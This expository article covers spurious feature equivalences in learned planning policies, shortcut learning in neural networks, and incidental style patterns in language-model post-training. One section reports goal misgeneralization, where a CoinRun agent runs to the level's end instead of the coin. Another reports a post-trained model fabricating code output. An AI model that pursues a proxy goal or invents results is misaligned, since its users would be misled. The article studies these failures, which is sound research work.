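Chen's study of more than a million planning runs, the source of the earlier lasso results, includes a second test of pruning. Its 1,152 combinations of settings used one to eight rounds of recolouring and either no pruning or MaxSAT combined with deleting rare features.

The best single configuration solved 447 problems with pruning and 444 without it, and 444 was the best result for any unpruned model. Pruning made more difference to speed, raising a score that rewards fast solutions from 376 to 386.

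Chen's list of leading configurations contains eight pairs that differ only in pruning, all with one round of recolouring. Pruning raised the number of problems solved in four pairs and lowered it in four. The changes ranged from a loss of 8 to a gain of 14, with an average gain of 2.

The best results in individual domains differed more:

| | No pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Best single configuration, all domains | 444 | 447 |
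| Best result in Blocksworld | 66 | 50 |
| Best result in Satellite | 46 | 51 |
| Sum of the best results in each domain | 504 | 492 |

The figures for a domain can come from different configurations, so comparing them does not show the effect of pruning alone. In Blocksworld, the best result with a single round was also 50, and reaching 66 took two or three rounds. No pruned model with more rounds beat 50, which suggests that pruning removed something useful that the later rounds had added.

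The gap between the pruned and unpruned results in Satellite is weaker evidence, because reimplementing the original planner changed the result by as much. When Chen reimplemented it in the WLPlan software, with no intended change to the method, the number of Satellite problems solved fell from 53 to 48. In Blocksworld, the number fell only from 75 to 74.

Even the Blocksworld result doesn't show that merging duplicates is harmful, because Chen's pruning also deleted features that appeared less than 1 per cent of the time. A rare feature may have no duplicate, so deleting it may lose its information altogether, even on the training states.

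Hao and colleagues tested MaxSAT both alone and followed by the deletion of rare features, which allows a more direct comparison. Deleting rare features lowered the number of problems solved in all eight settings, by between 7 and 61. In Blocksworld, with LP, plan data and four rounds, the planner solved 83 problems without pruning, 83 with MaxSAT alone and 60 when rare features were also deleted. Chen's Blocksworld loss is therefore more likely to come from deleting rare features than from merging duplicates. The comparison is not exact, because Chen describes the MaxSAT step as iterative, whereas Hao and colleagues ran it once on the complete set.

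Rare features matter, perhaps because the test problems are larger than the training problems. A pattern that hardly ever occurs in problems with a few blocks can be common in problems with hundreds.

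## Can a learner that keeps only the simplest feature recover from a wrong choice?

A learner can recover from choosing the wrong feature if the right one is still available, but new training states do not bring back a feature it deleted before training. Bonet and Geffner's policy learner, for example, first deletes every feature that matches a simpler one on its training data, then improves its policy in a loop. It can choose different features in each round, but only from those left after the deletion.

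### Features written in a description logic

The features come from a description logic, a formal language for describing objects and how they are related. A *concept* describes a set of objects, such as the clear blocks, which have nothing on top. A *role* describes pairs of objects, such as each block and the block it rests on. *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages* (Martín and Geffner, 2004) already used such a language to learn policies.

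A grammar combines a domain's concepts and roles into longer formulas, up to a chosen complexity, which is the number of symbols in the formula. Each concept then gives a feature, whose value is the number of objects in the set. Three concepts matter for the blocks example:

| Concept | Blocks in the set | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ¬clear | Blocks with another block on top | 2 |
| ∃on.⊤ | Blocks that rest on another block (*f*) | 3 |
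| ∃on⁺.target | Blocks above A at any height (*g*) | 4 |

Here ∃on means "rests on a member of", ⊤ stands for all objects, and the plus sign extends *on* to any number of steps down. The target is the block that the goal requires to be clear.

A *general policy* is a set of rules over such features. Each rule has conditions (which features must be zero or positive) and effects (which features must rise or fall). Clearing A without a gripper takes only one rule, which is to make a move that lowers *g* whenever *g* is positive. The rule doesn't refer to any particular block, so it applies to problems of any size.

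### Two tests for redundancy

Bonet and Geffner remove redundant features from the pool by comparing them on a set of training transitions. A feature is redundant if it is equivalent to another in either of the two ways introduced earlier. Two features pass the *value test* if they have the same value in every state that appears in the transitions. They pass the *change test* if, in every transition, both start at zero or both start positive, and then both rise, both fall or both stay the same.

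Of two equivalent features, the one with the lower complexity stays. If their complexities are equal, a fixed ordering decides.

Features that pass the value test always pass the change test, so the change test determines what stays in the pool. It can merge features whose values never match. Suppose A has three blocks on it, the other two blocks form a pair, and a plan clears A without touching the pair. Along this plan, *f* takes the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and *g* takes the values 3, 2, 1, 0. Both are positive at the start of every transition and fall across it, so the change test treats them as equivalent. Only a different kind of transition would distinguish them, such as unstacking the pair, which lowers *f* but not *g*.

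In an earlier, stricter version of the method, Bonet and colleagues dropped a concept only if it described the same set of objects as a previous concept in every sampled state. By that standard, ¬clear and ∃on.⊤ both stay. Their counts are always equal, because each stacked block covers exactly one other, but they describe different blocks.

Comparing sets also protects the formulas that the grammar builds later, because replacing a concept with one that describes the same set in every sampled state doesn't change which objects a longer formula describes in those states. The greedy pruning of colour counts described earlier lacks this protection. Comparing sets would still not have saved *g*, because in the training states of the blocks example, the blocks that rest on another block are exactly the blocks above A.

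### What the shorter formula leads to

In the blocks example, *f* and *g* pass both tests, so the learner keeps *f*, the shorter feature, and removes *g* from the pool. With the full grammar, ¬clear is even shorter and would replace *f*, but its count equals *f* in every state, so the outcome would be the same.

Each condition makes a formula longer, so a learner that prefers short formulas leaves out any condition that makes no difference on the training states. Here it leaves out the condition that the blocks must be above A.

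As in the earlier table, a linear heuristic that uses only *f* predicts four moves for the state with a tower of five, where A is already clear.

The same mistake does less harm to a rule-based policy. Its rule becomes "if *f* is positive, make a move that lowers *f*." Like the greedy search described earlier, the policy may take another tower apart before it clears A. But it always succeeds, because every move lowers *f*, and A is clear by the time *f* reaches zero.

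That success depends on having enough room on the table. Suppose the table has space for only two towers. One has two blocks on top of A, and the other is made of the remaining three blocks. The only useful move is to put the top block of A's tower on the other tower, which lowers *g* from 2 to 1 but leaves *f* at 4. No legal move lowers *f*, so the policy is stuck.

### How the learning loop uses failures

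Bonet and Geffner's loop turns such failures into new training data:

1. A planner solves the training problems. The steps of one plan become the first *good* transitions.
2. The learner selects features from the pool. Each good transition must change at least one of them, and each *bad* transition must differ from every good one in how it changes some selected feature. Every goal state must also differ from every other state in whether some selected feature is zero.
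3. Each good transition becomes a rule that records which selected features were zero or positive and which rose or fell.
4. The learner runs the policy. If it reaches a state where no rule applies, the planner supplies a good transition from there. If it reaches a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach, the last step becomes a bad transition. Either way, the learner returns to step 2.
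5. Once the policy solves the problem in use, the learner tries it on the whole training set. If it fails on another problem, the loop changes the problems in use and starts again.

Step 2 is a hitting set problem, like the one in the previous section, with one set of features for each requirement. The learner solves it greedily, favouring features that meet many unmet requirements relative to their complexity. For clearing a block, a single plan with seven transitions gave 14 requirements. Each of the seven transitions had to change something, and the goal state had to differ from each of the seven earlier states, and two features were enough to meet all 14.

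The selection must also guarantee that the policy terminates. The learner must be able to rank the features so that, while a lower-ranked feature stays the same, the next can only rise or only fall. Since every feature has a smallest and a largest value in any given problem, the policy can't run forever, whatever the features mean. A wrong feature therefore can't make the policy loop; it can only leave it without a move or lead it into a dead end.

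### Whether a deleted feature can return

The loop selects features again in every round, so it can drop one it chose earlier and use one it passed over. It made 17 selections before the policy worked in Logistics with one truck, and 66 in general Blocksworld. But the pool of features is an input to the algorithm. The loop adds transitions and changes which problems it uses, but it never repeats the redundancy tests. In the published algorithm, a deleted feature therefore does not return, even when it differs from its replacement in a new state. *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026), a tutorial, describes the same design, in which failures add requirements but the pool stays the same.

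In the example with the crowded table, the planner would supply the missing move, and step 2 would then require a feature whose value the move changes. The number of blocks above A is such a feature, but the learner has deleted it, along with every longer formula for the same number, because they all matched *f* in training. One of the remaining features may work instead, such as one that checks whether a block is exactly two levels above A. That feature handles towers of only one height, and taller towers need more features and rules. If the move changes none of the remaining features, learning fails.

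Raising the limit on complexity would not help, because *g* would still match a shorter formula on the same states. The user has to rebuild the pool with the new states included. DLPlan, the library behind these pools, can do this. RWTH Aachen, Geffner's university, says the library's generator produces features that differ on a given set of states.

In *Prompt, Prove, Patch* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes features and rules, and a checker looks for states where the policy has no move or can loop. A generator then creates new features from the states where the policy failed, so features can be added in any round instead of coming from a fixed pool. In 14 of 15 domains, this produced a policy that the checker proved correct on the training problems and that solved all the held-out ones. Drexler and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to a limit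 of their feature language.

Both loops react only to failure. On a table with enough room, the policy built on *f* never fails, so nothing would trigger either loop to look for *g*.

### Policies for 20 of 34 domains

Bonet and Geffner tried their method on 34 domains and found policies that solved every training problem in 20 of them. In 14 of the 20, the final policy came from a single problem's plan, in some cases with extra transitions from the loop. The pools for the 20 domains held between 2,900 and 262,509 features, far more than earlier methods of this kind could handle. Five of the domains show the range of results:

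| Domain | Features in pool | Features selected | Rules | Larger problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a block | 13,579 | 2 | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Blocksworld, general goals | 100,897 | 7 | 24 | 30 of 30 |
| Logistics, one truck | 262,509 | 5 | 8 | 55 of 55 |
| Childsnack | 2,900 | 6 | 8 | 50 of 120 |
| Sokoban, one stone | 115,214 | 15 | 50 | None reported |

The policy for clearing a block succeeded on all the larger problems, so the coincidence between *f* and *g* caused no visible failures there. Bonet and Geffner do not specify which transitions they used for the redundancy tests. If the transitions came from many of the 53 training problems, some may have involved a second tower and distinguished the two features.

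In the reported tests on larger problems, the policies solved every problem in 13 of 14 domains and 41.7 per cent in Childsnack. The perfect results overstate how good the policies were in three of the 13 domains, general Blocksworld and two versions of the 8-puzzle, because a limited search helped them. When no move matched a rule, the search looked several moves ahead for a state that did. The Blocksworld policy, trained on 10 blocks and tested on 20 to 45, seldom needed this help.

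A learner that prefers simple features can still produce a complex policy if no small set of features in the pool meets all the requirements. The Sokoban policy took almost eight hours to learn and solves eight training problems on a seven-by-seven grid. It has 50 rules learned from 94 good transitions, about one rule for every two examples, and Bonet and Geffner describe it as highly overfitted.

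Bonet and Geffner do not attribute any of these failures to merged features. Of the 14 domains without a policy, the learner ran out of time on three. In each of the other 11, at least one good transition changed no feature in the pool, which they mostly attribute to the limits of the grammar. They give no cause for the poor result in Childsnack. The policy there was learned from 15 good transitions in one problem, so features could easily have coincided, but that is not evidence that a coincidence caused the failures.

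Merging is an unlikely cause in at least three of the 11 domains, because learning failed there on the first plan. If the redundancy tests included that plan, any deleted feature that changed across one of its transitions had a replacement that changed too. In the other eight, learning failed later, possibly on a transition that the tests had not included. One could check this by rebuilding the pool with the later transitions and seeing whether a suitable feature appears.

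### Why the simplest policy often generalises

Preferring simplicity has worked well. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) used a solver to find the policy with the lowest total complexity among those that solved the training problems. They argue that such a policy generalises better than an arbitrary one that fits. In nine domains, the policies they learned from small problems also solved much larger ones. Their Blocksworld policy, which has one rule and three features, was learned from problems with five blocks and solved 100 problems with 10 to 30 blocks.

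A counting argument supports this preference. There are few short formulas, so it is unlikely that any wrong one among them fits by luck. Suppose each wrong feature gives a wrong answer on 5 per cent of the source's states. It then fits 200 independent states with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. With 20 such features, the chance that any of them fits is at most 0.0007. With 262,509, we should expect about nine to fit.

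This argument doesn't apply to a structural coincidence, where formula length, not the amount of data, decides whether the wrong feature stays. Francès and colleagues reduced this danger by giving the solver every reachable state of each training problem. In a five-block problem, these include states with a second tower, where *f* and *g* differ. Bonet and Geffner gave up this complete coverage to handle training problems with millions of states.

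Training on every state of the training problems is not enough if those problems are too small. In two-block problems, the number of blocks directly on A always equals the number above A at any height. The formula for the number directly on A is one symbol shorter, so the simplest policy is to make a move that lowers that number. In a tower of three with A at the bottom, the only legal move takes off the top block. The number directly on A stays at one, so the policy does not allow the move. Francès and colleagues therefore chose training problems large enough to avoid overfitting but small enough to list every state.

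A formula's length also depends on the domain's vocabulary. If *above* were a built-in relation, with the same blocks and legal moves, the formula for *g* would need three symbols, the same as *f*, and the learner would use the fixed ordering to choose between them.

Keeping more features does not solve the problem by itself. In *Concept Languages as Expert Input for Generalized Planning*, by de Graaff, Corrêa and Pommerening, a person adds features wherever a learned heuristic does badly, and a program fits the weights. This worked well in two simple domains. But in Termes, where a robot builds structures from blocks, two versions of the heuristic scored about 5 with two features and 0 with 18. De Graaff and colleagues had expected the program to give misleading features a weight of zero, but it did not. One reason they give is that the training problems were not representative, because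 no training plan ended with the robot placing a block.

### What a proof can settle

Tests on larger problems can expose a wrong feature, but passing them cannot rule one out when the class of problems is infinite. Because these policies consist of readable rules, a person can sometimes prove that one works on the whole class. In a domain without dead ends, Francès and colleagues need to show two things:

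- The policy is *complete*: in every state that does not meet the goal, some legal move matches a rule.
- The policy is *descending*: every move that matches a rule lowers a fixed list of whole numbers, where later numbers count only if the earlier ones stay the same.

The list cannot go down for ever, so the policy must stop, and completeness means that it can stop only at a goal.

For clearing a block with a gripper, the list has two numbers. The first is the number of blocks above the target, and the second is 1 if the gripper holds a block and 0 if not. Picking up a block from above the target lowers the first number. Putting that block down elsewhere leaves the first number unchanged and lowers the second from 1 to 0. A suitable move always exists, because a held block can go on the table, and an empty gripper can pick up the top block of the target's tower. The policy therefore works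 for any number of blocks.

Francès and colleagues give proofs of this kind for eight of their nine policies. For Spanner, where leaving a needed tool behind makes the problem unsolvable, they give only an informal argument. Bonet and Geffner's termination condition automatically rules out endless runs, which is one part of such a proof. The other part is to prove that the policy always has a move and avoids dead ends, and for their 20 policies they report tests instead. Drexler and colleagues' checker covers everything a policy allows, but only on the training problems.

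The same method proves that the policy built on *f* is complete and descending, even though *f* is the wrong feature. If A is covered, at least one block rests on another, and moving the top block of that tower to the table lowers *f* by 1. For the policy that counts only blocks directly on A, the completeness step of the proof fails, and looking for the reason leads to the tower of three, a separating state.

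The proof for *f* also assumes that the table always has room for another block. This assumption is easy to miss in testing, because a policy that can get stuck on a small table could still pass a thousand tests on large ones.

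## What do neural networks do when two conditions fit the training data equally well?

When two conditions fit the training data equally well, a neural network usually relies on the one easier for it to compute. The learners in the earlier sections received their features ready-made, so two identical columns had equal gradients. A network that works from raw data has to compute each condition itself, and it learns the easier one first. Once that condition gives the right answers, little error remains to drive learning of the other.

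### Blocks without ready-made features

Suppose a model for clearing block A receives only basic facts. With six blocks, there are 30 facts of the form "X rests on Y", each 1 if true and 0 if false. *f*, the number of blocks resting on another block, is the sum of these inputs. *g*, the number of blocks above A, is not a weighted sum of them, because "C rests on B" counts towards *g* only if B is above A.

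Now train a linear model on these facts, starting from zero weights, with all 326 arrangements in which *f* equals *g*. Gradient descent arrives at the minimum-norm solution. Swapping the names of the other five blocks leaves this training set unchanged, so every fact of the form "X rests on A" gets the same weight *p*, and every fact about one of the five resting on another gets the same weight *q*. A tower with *k* blocks above A takes *k* moves to clear, so

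p + (k − 1)q = k for every k from 1 to 5

The only solution is p = q = 1. The five facts about what A rests on are never true in training, so their weights stay at zero.

For the state where A is clear and the other five blocks form a tower, this model predicts 4 moves, as if it used only *f*. The even split, which predicted 2, no longer occurs because the model can only add up facts, and computing *g* requires chaining them. A network with hidden layers could compute *g*, but a plain sum already gives the right answer on the training states.

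### How a small advantage grows

In a network with several layers, a signal passes through a series of weights that multiply each other. The simplest version gives each condition its own chain of two equal weights. Suppose both conditions always indicate the correct answer, which is 1, but the easy one reaches the network as a signal twice as strong:

prediction = 2u² + v²

Here *u* is each weight in the easy chain and *v* is each weight in the hard chain. Under gradient descent on the squared error, a weight grows in proportion to its own size, the strength of its signal and the remaining error, so growth compounds. If *u* and *v* both start at 0.01 and the steps are small, training ends with the easy condition contributing 0.993 of the prediction and the hard one 0.007. A linear model with one weight per signal would end at 0.8 and 0.2, the same split as for the load in kilograms and *f*.

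If the two signals are equally strong, each step multiplies both weights by the same factor. Training then preserves the ratio between the weights, whereas in the linear model it preserves the difference between them. Starting weights of 0.1 and 0.01 lead to final contributions of 0.99 and 0.01.

This calculation assumes that each signal has its own separate chain. If both signals passed through one shared layer of linear units with small starting weights, the contributions would again end near 0.8 and 0.2. Nonlinear units make separate chains possible because different units can respond to different conditions.

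Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which scales each example's effect on the weights by the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. In a two-class problem, this probability starts at about 50 per cent. If the easy condition alone raises the log-odds of the right answer to 5, the probability falls to 0.7 per cent, and updates to the weights for the hard condition shrink to about one seventy-fifth of their initial size.

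Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed this effect, which earlier work had named, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). To demonstrate it, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When a small shift left a narrow gap between the groups, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and switching to Adam did not change this.

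A penalty on large outputs did restore the curved boundary. This supports the explanation, because the penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that the remaining error vanishes. Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that when two interacting features differ in strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network whose behaviour stays almost linear in its weights throughout training.

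### Easy and hard features that predict equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran an early controlled test in *What shapes feature representations?* They generated images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one training set, each shape always had its own colour, so either feature was enough to identify the class. In another, each shape always had its own texture.

Researchers trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images in seven classes. In the first set, colour and shape predicted the class equally well, and in the second, shape and texture did. The researchers then tested how well a simple linear classifier could recover each feature from a network's internal activations, using images in which the features varied independently. When AlexNet had been trained on the first set, the classifier recovered colour almost perfectly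 but shape much less well, and in some layers less well than from an untrained network. When AlexNet had been trained on the second set, the classifier recovered shape better than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same order of colour, shape and texture, and the classifier also recovered the features in that order before any training.

The first experiment measured what information a network contains, but the network's answers may not depend on all of it. A second experiment tested what the answers depend on. Each example was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the second half contained a hard one based on *XOR* ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two entries is 1. The hard feature indicated the correct label in 90 per cent of examples, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the easy feature's rate from 50 to 100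 per cent. To see which feature a trained network used, they tested it on data where only one of the features predicted the label.

The networks already preferred the easy feature when it was right in only 80 per cent of examples, and the preference was well established by the time both features were right in 90 per cent. The two features coincided only approximately. When the easy feature was right in 80 per cent of examples and the hard feature in 90 per cent, about 67 of the 256 training examples separated them, and the hard feature was right on about 46 of those. The network could have used these examples to correct its choice, but it may have memorised them instead, which is easy with so few.

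A network can learn the easy feature first and later come to use the hard feature more. This happened when the easy feature was right in only 65 per cent of examples, which left enough error to make the networks learn the hard feature too.

The preference can be extreme when two features coincide exactly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which one class always paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other always paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Replacing the photograph did not change the trained networks' predictions, so the predictions depended entirely on the digit. Larger networks and groups of networks behaved the same way. The 2026 paper describes a different way of selecting features that leads networks to use the photographs, so the result depends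 partly on the training method.

### What makes a condition easy

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features, each a noisy indicator of the label, and made one more available by increasing its scale. They then tested the trained model on a grid covering all combinations of the two features to see which one it used.

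When each feature alone predicted 90 per cent of labels, networks with nonlinear units relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they did so even when it was less predictive, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, because the features disagreed on many training examples and so the data determined the best linear weights at any scale. In the earlier example, *f* and the load never disagreed in training, which is why changing units from kilograms to grams changed which one a linear model relied on.

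A feature's size in an image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and a standard image network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more of the picture.

They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let *a* be a feature's scale and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network favours the feature with the larger product *a*μ. If two features are equally predictive, it always favours the one with the larger scale, which is the more available one. A feature that predicts 90 per cent of labels has μ = 1.28. The network favours a second feature with twice the scale if that feature's μ is above 0.64, which corresponds to predicting about 74 per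 cent of labels. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, not its strength.

Availability and predictivity may not be fully separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, on a related measure, a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases.

The design of the network also affects which condition is easier to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. Shape and position both predicted the label perfectly, and the network used position. Its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues point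 out that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Networks do not always learn the rule that a person would call simpler. In the bracket experiment of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, some networks largely followed the nesting rule, although the simpler counting rule fitted the training strings equally well. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks with specially designed units that favour complex functions over simple ones.

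### A theorem about XOR and a shortcut

The experiments show a preference but don't prove that ordinary training must produce it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove it for one case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Every example is a list of *d* entries, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the XOR rule. Neither of these two entries alone gives any information about the label, because both labels are equally likely whether the entry is 1 or −1.

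The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computing each step from a new batch of random examples.

The theorem concerns what happens as *d* grows, and it assumes that:

- λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*;
- the initial weights and the learning rate η are small, within limits that depend on *d*;
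- the number of hidden units is larger than log⁵*d* but no larger than a fixed power of *d*;
- each batch has many more than *d* log⁶*d* / θ² examples, where θ is the size of the initial weights.

Then, with probability close to 1, at some point within about log(*d*)/η steps, the network is right on almost every example where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost every example where it disagrees. Guessing would get about half of the second group right, so the network is following the third entry.

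Glasgow had already proved that the same kind of network can learn XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut causes the failure.

The proof follows the weights through three phases. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third entry takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. In the second phase, each step adds roughly η(|*w*| + θ) to the size of this shortcut weight *w*. The part of the weights that detects XOR grows by at most an amount of the same form, but with the second term smaller by a factor of about √*d*, apart from powers of log *d*. Both parts can compound, but the shortcut grows much faster early on. In the third phase, which takes up most of the training, the shortcut already gives confident, correct answers on most examples, and this confidence exponentially reduces the growth of the XOR part.

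The shortcut in this theorem is only partly correlated with the label, so training includes examples on which the shortcut is wrong, although their share tends to zero as *d* grows. In one simulation with 100 entries and λ = 0.1, the shortcut was wrong on about 500 of the 5,000 examples in each batch, yet the XOR weights stayed small. The definition of the data excludes λ = 0, where the shortcut would always match the label. That case should favour the shortcut even more, because no example would contradict it.

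If λ stays constant as *d* grows, the theorem does not apply. In simulations with larger values of λ, some hidden units began to detect XOR after about 500 steps. The network kept the shortcut in other units but could eventually classify both groups of examples correctly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with an idealised calculation for a single unit. The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it matches its reliability. With λ = 0.1, for instance, the network then gives 90 per cent probability to the answer that the shortcut indicates. The error that remains lets the XOR weight grow exponentially at the rate

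R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 5 times as long to overtake the shortcut with λ = 0.01 as with λ = 0.1, and about 32 times as long with λ = 0.001. As λ approaches zero, the rate also approaches zero, so the time grows without limit. These ratios are more useful than the absolute times because the calculation omits ways in which the shortcut suppresses XOR in a full network.

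### How many exceptions justify a harder rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They compare learning to compressing the training labels into a two-part message, which describes a rule and then corrects its mistakes. A learner that minimises the total length should switch to a more complex rule only when this shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the description.

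For example, suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and a complex rule that is always right takes 50. If the simple rule is right on 90 per cent of examples, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter message once there are 86 examples. If the simple rule is right on 99 per cent, that takes about 500 examples. If it is right on every example, neither rule needs corrections, and the simple rule gives the shorter message however many examples there are.

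Marty and colleagues found that neural networks trained on partly synthetic data moved from simple to complex features in the order this account predicts. The account does not cover training time, which also mattered in the XOR simulations.

### CoinRun and the coin that never moved

The same thing can happen when a network learns to act. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. They generated 100,000 training levels with different layouts but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

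During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" coincided exactly. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so moving the coin had not simply confused it. Training on many different levels had taught it to play well, but none of those levels separated the two goals.

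The coin did have some influence. The agent missed it and reached the end less often than the rate calculated for an agent that could not see the coin, even though it had only seen coins at the end during training.

A third condition, reaching the wall, coincided with the other two. To separate it from moving right, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. This is strong evidence that its actions followed a rule closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall".

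The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference. When the agent passed through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. The two outputs share most of one network, but they came to depend on different conditions that had always coincided in training.

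Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels, so that the coin and the end of the level no longer always coincided. Random placement in 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 if the total was still 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. They give the rates only in a plot. An earlier blog post on the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), contains a similar plot, which the commenter adamShimi read as showing that these failures fell to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose.

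By comparison, the network in the XOR simulation kept relying on its shortcut even though 10 per cent of the examples contradicted it. One likely reason for the difference is that a coin is visible, so detecting it is not much harder than detecting the end of a level, while XOR gives a network almost no signal to start from.

Some variation in the training data is too slight to help much. In a maze game, an agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and afterwards it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a small region around the corner during training, going to the corner still brought the agent close to it. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

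A different maze test compared colour with shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In training, the target had been both yellow and a line every time the agent received a reward. Hermann and Lampinen found the same preference for colour in image classifiers.

### Incidental patterns in language-model training

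Developers turn a language model into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses many separate datasets for skills such as solving mathematics problems, writing code and refusing harmful requests. Each dataset has its own style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to connect a dataset's style with the behaviour it teaches. They could trace several cases in Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, to their source because Ai2 has published the training data.

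When a mathematics problem has two numbered parts, for example, Tülu 3 often ends its answer with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples. The phrase is in the answers to 93 per cent of the two-part problems, so the format and the phrase coincide only approximately.

To test whether these examples caused the habit, Murray and colleagues trained models on different amounts of the data, with the phrase either kept or removed. Models that never saw the phrase in these examples never used it, which rules out the model's earlier training as the cause. When the researchers added two-part problems without the phrase, the models used it less often. The models seem to have learned roughly how often the phrase follows the format in the training data. If the models matched that frequency exactly, adding an equal number of examples without the phrase would cut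 the rate from 93 to about 47 per cent.

The added examples made the format a less reliable sign that the phrase should follow, but they did not help the model distinguish the format from some other cause. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the format matters. Testing this would require questions with numbered parts but no mathematics, or mathematics problems in a single part.

Another experiment did separate two conditions, a question's wording and its false premise. Tülu 3's data include about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the false premise. Within this group, every question had both the wording and a false premise. The trained model also rejected true premises in the same wording. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, so its answers depended at least partly on the wording.

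The separating examples were questions with the same wording but a true premise, answered normally. Either adding them or removing some of the false-premise questions made the model reject fewer true premises. In every version, it still rejected more than 90 per cent of false premises.

Changing only the style of a question can also show which condition a model uses. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the problems contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in its other mathematics data. In the same dataset, 65 per cent of the answers use a Python package called sympy. This coincidence is approximate too. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, the model used sympy 50 per cent more often. It could not run the code, so it often made up the output, and its accuracy fell.

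Reinforcement learning after the first stage of post-training strengthened some of these patterns and weakened others, but did not remove them. The version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights followed them most consistently, but the versions with 70 and 405 billion also learned them.

The cause is harder to establish when the training data are private. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, answered "no" in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?" It also answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues found no simple rule that explained which wordings failed.

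## How can a spurious equivalence be found and broken?

A developer can find a spurious equivalence by listing features with matching columns and looking for a state where they differ. Adding that state to the training set, with its correct answer, breaks the equivalence. In the blocks example, one such state is enough to correct the weights. A neural network that computes its own features has no ready-made columns to compare, so researchers instead train several models that fit the same labelled data but give different outputs on other inputs, then use a few more labels to choose one.

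### Listing features with matching columns

The 10,444 Blocksworld features that Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux generated form about 54.5 million pairs. A program can avoid comparing every pair by *hashing* each feature's column of values, which means computing a short code from those values. Identical columns always get the same code, so the program groups the features by code. Different columns occasionally share a code too, so it then compares the full columns within each group.

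To catch scaled and complementary columns as well, the program can put each column into a standard form before hashing it. For whole numbers, it subtracts the first entry from every entry, divides by the greatest common divisor, and flips the signs if the first nonzero entry is negative. On the three training states of the blocks example, this gives:

| Feature | Column | After subtracting | Standard form |
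|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, blocks resting on another block | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Load on A in kilograms | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2 |
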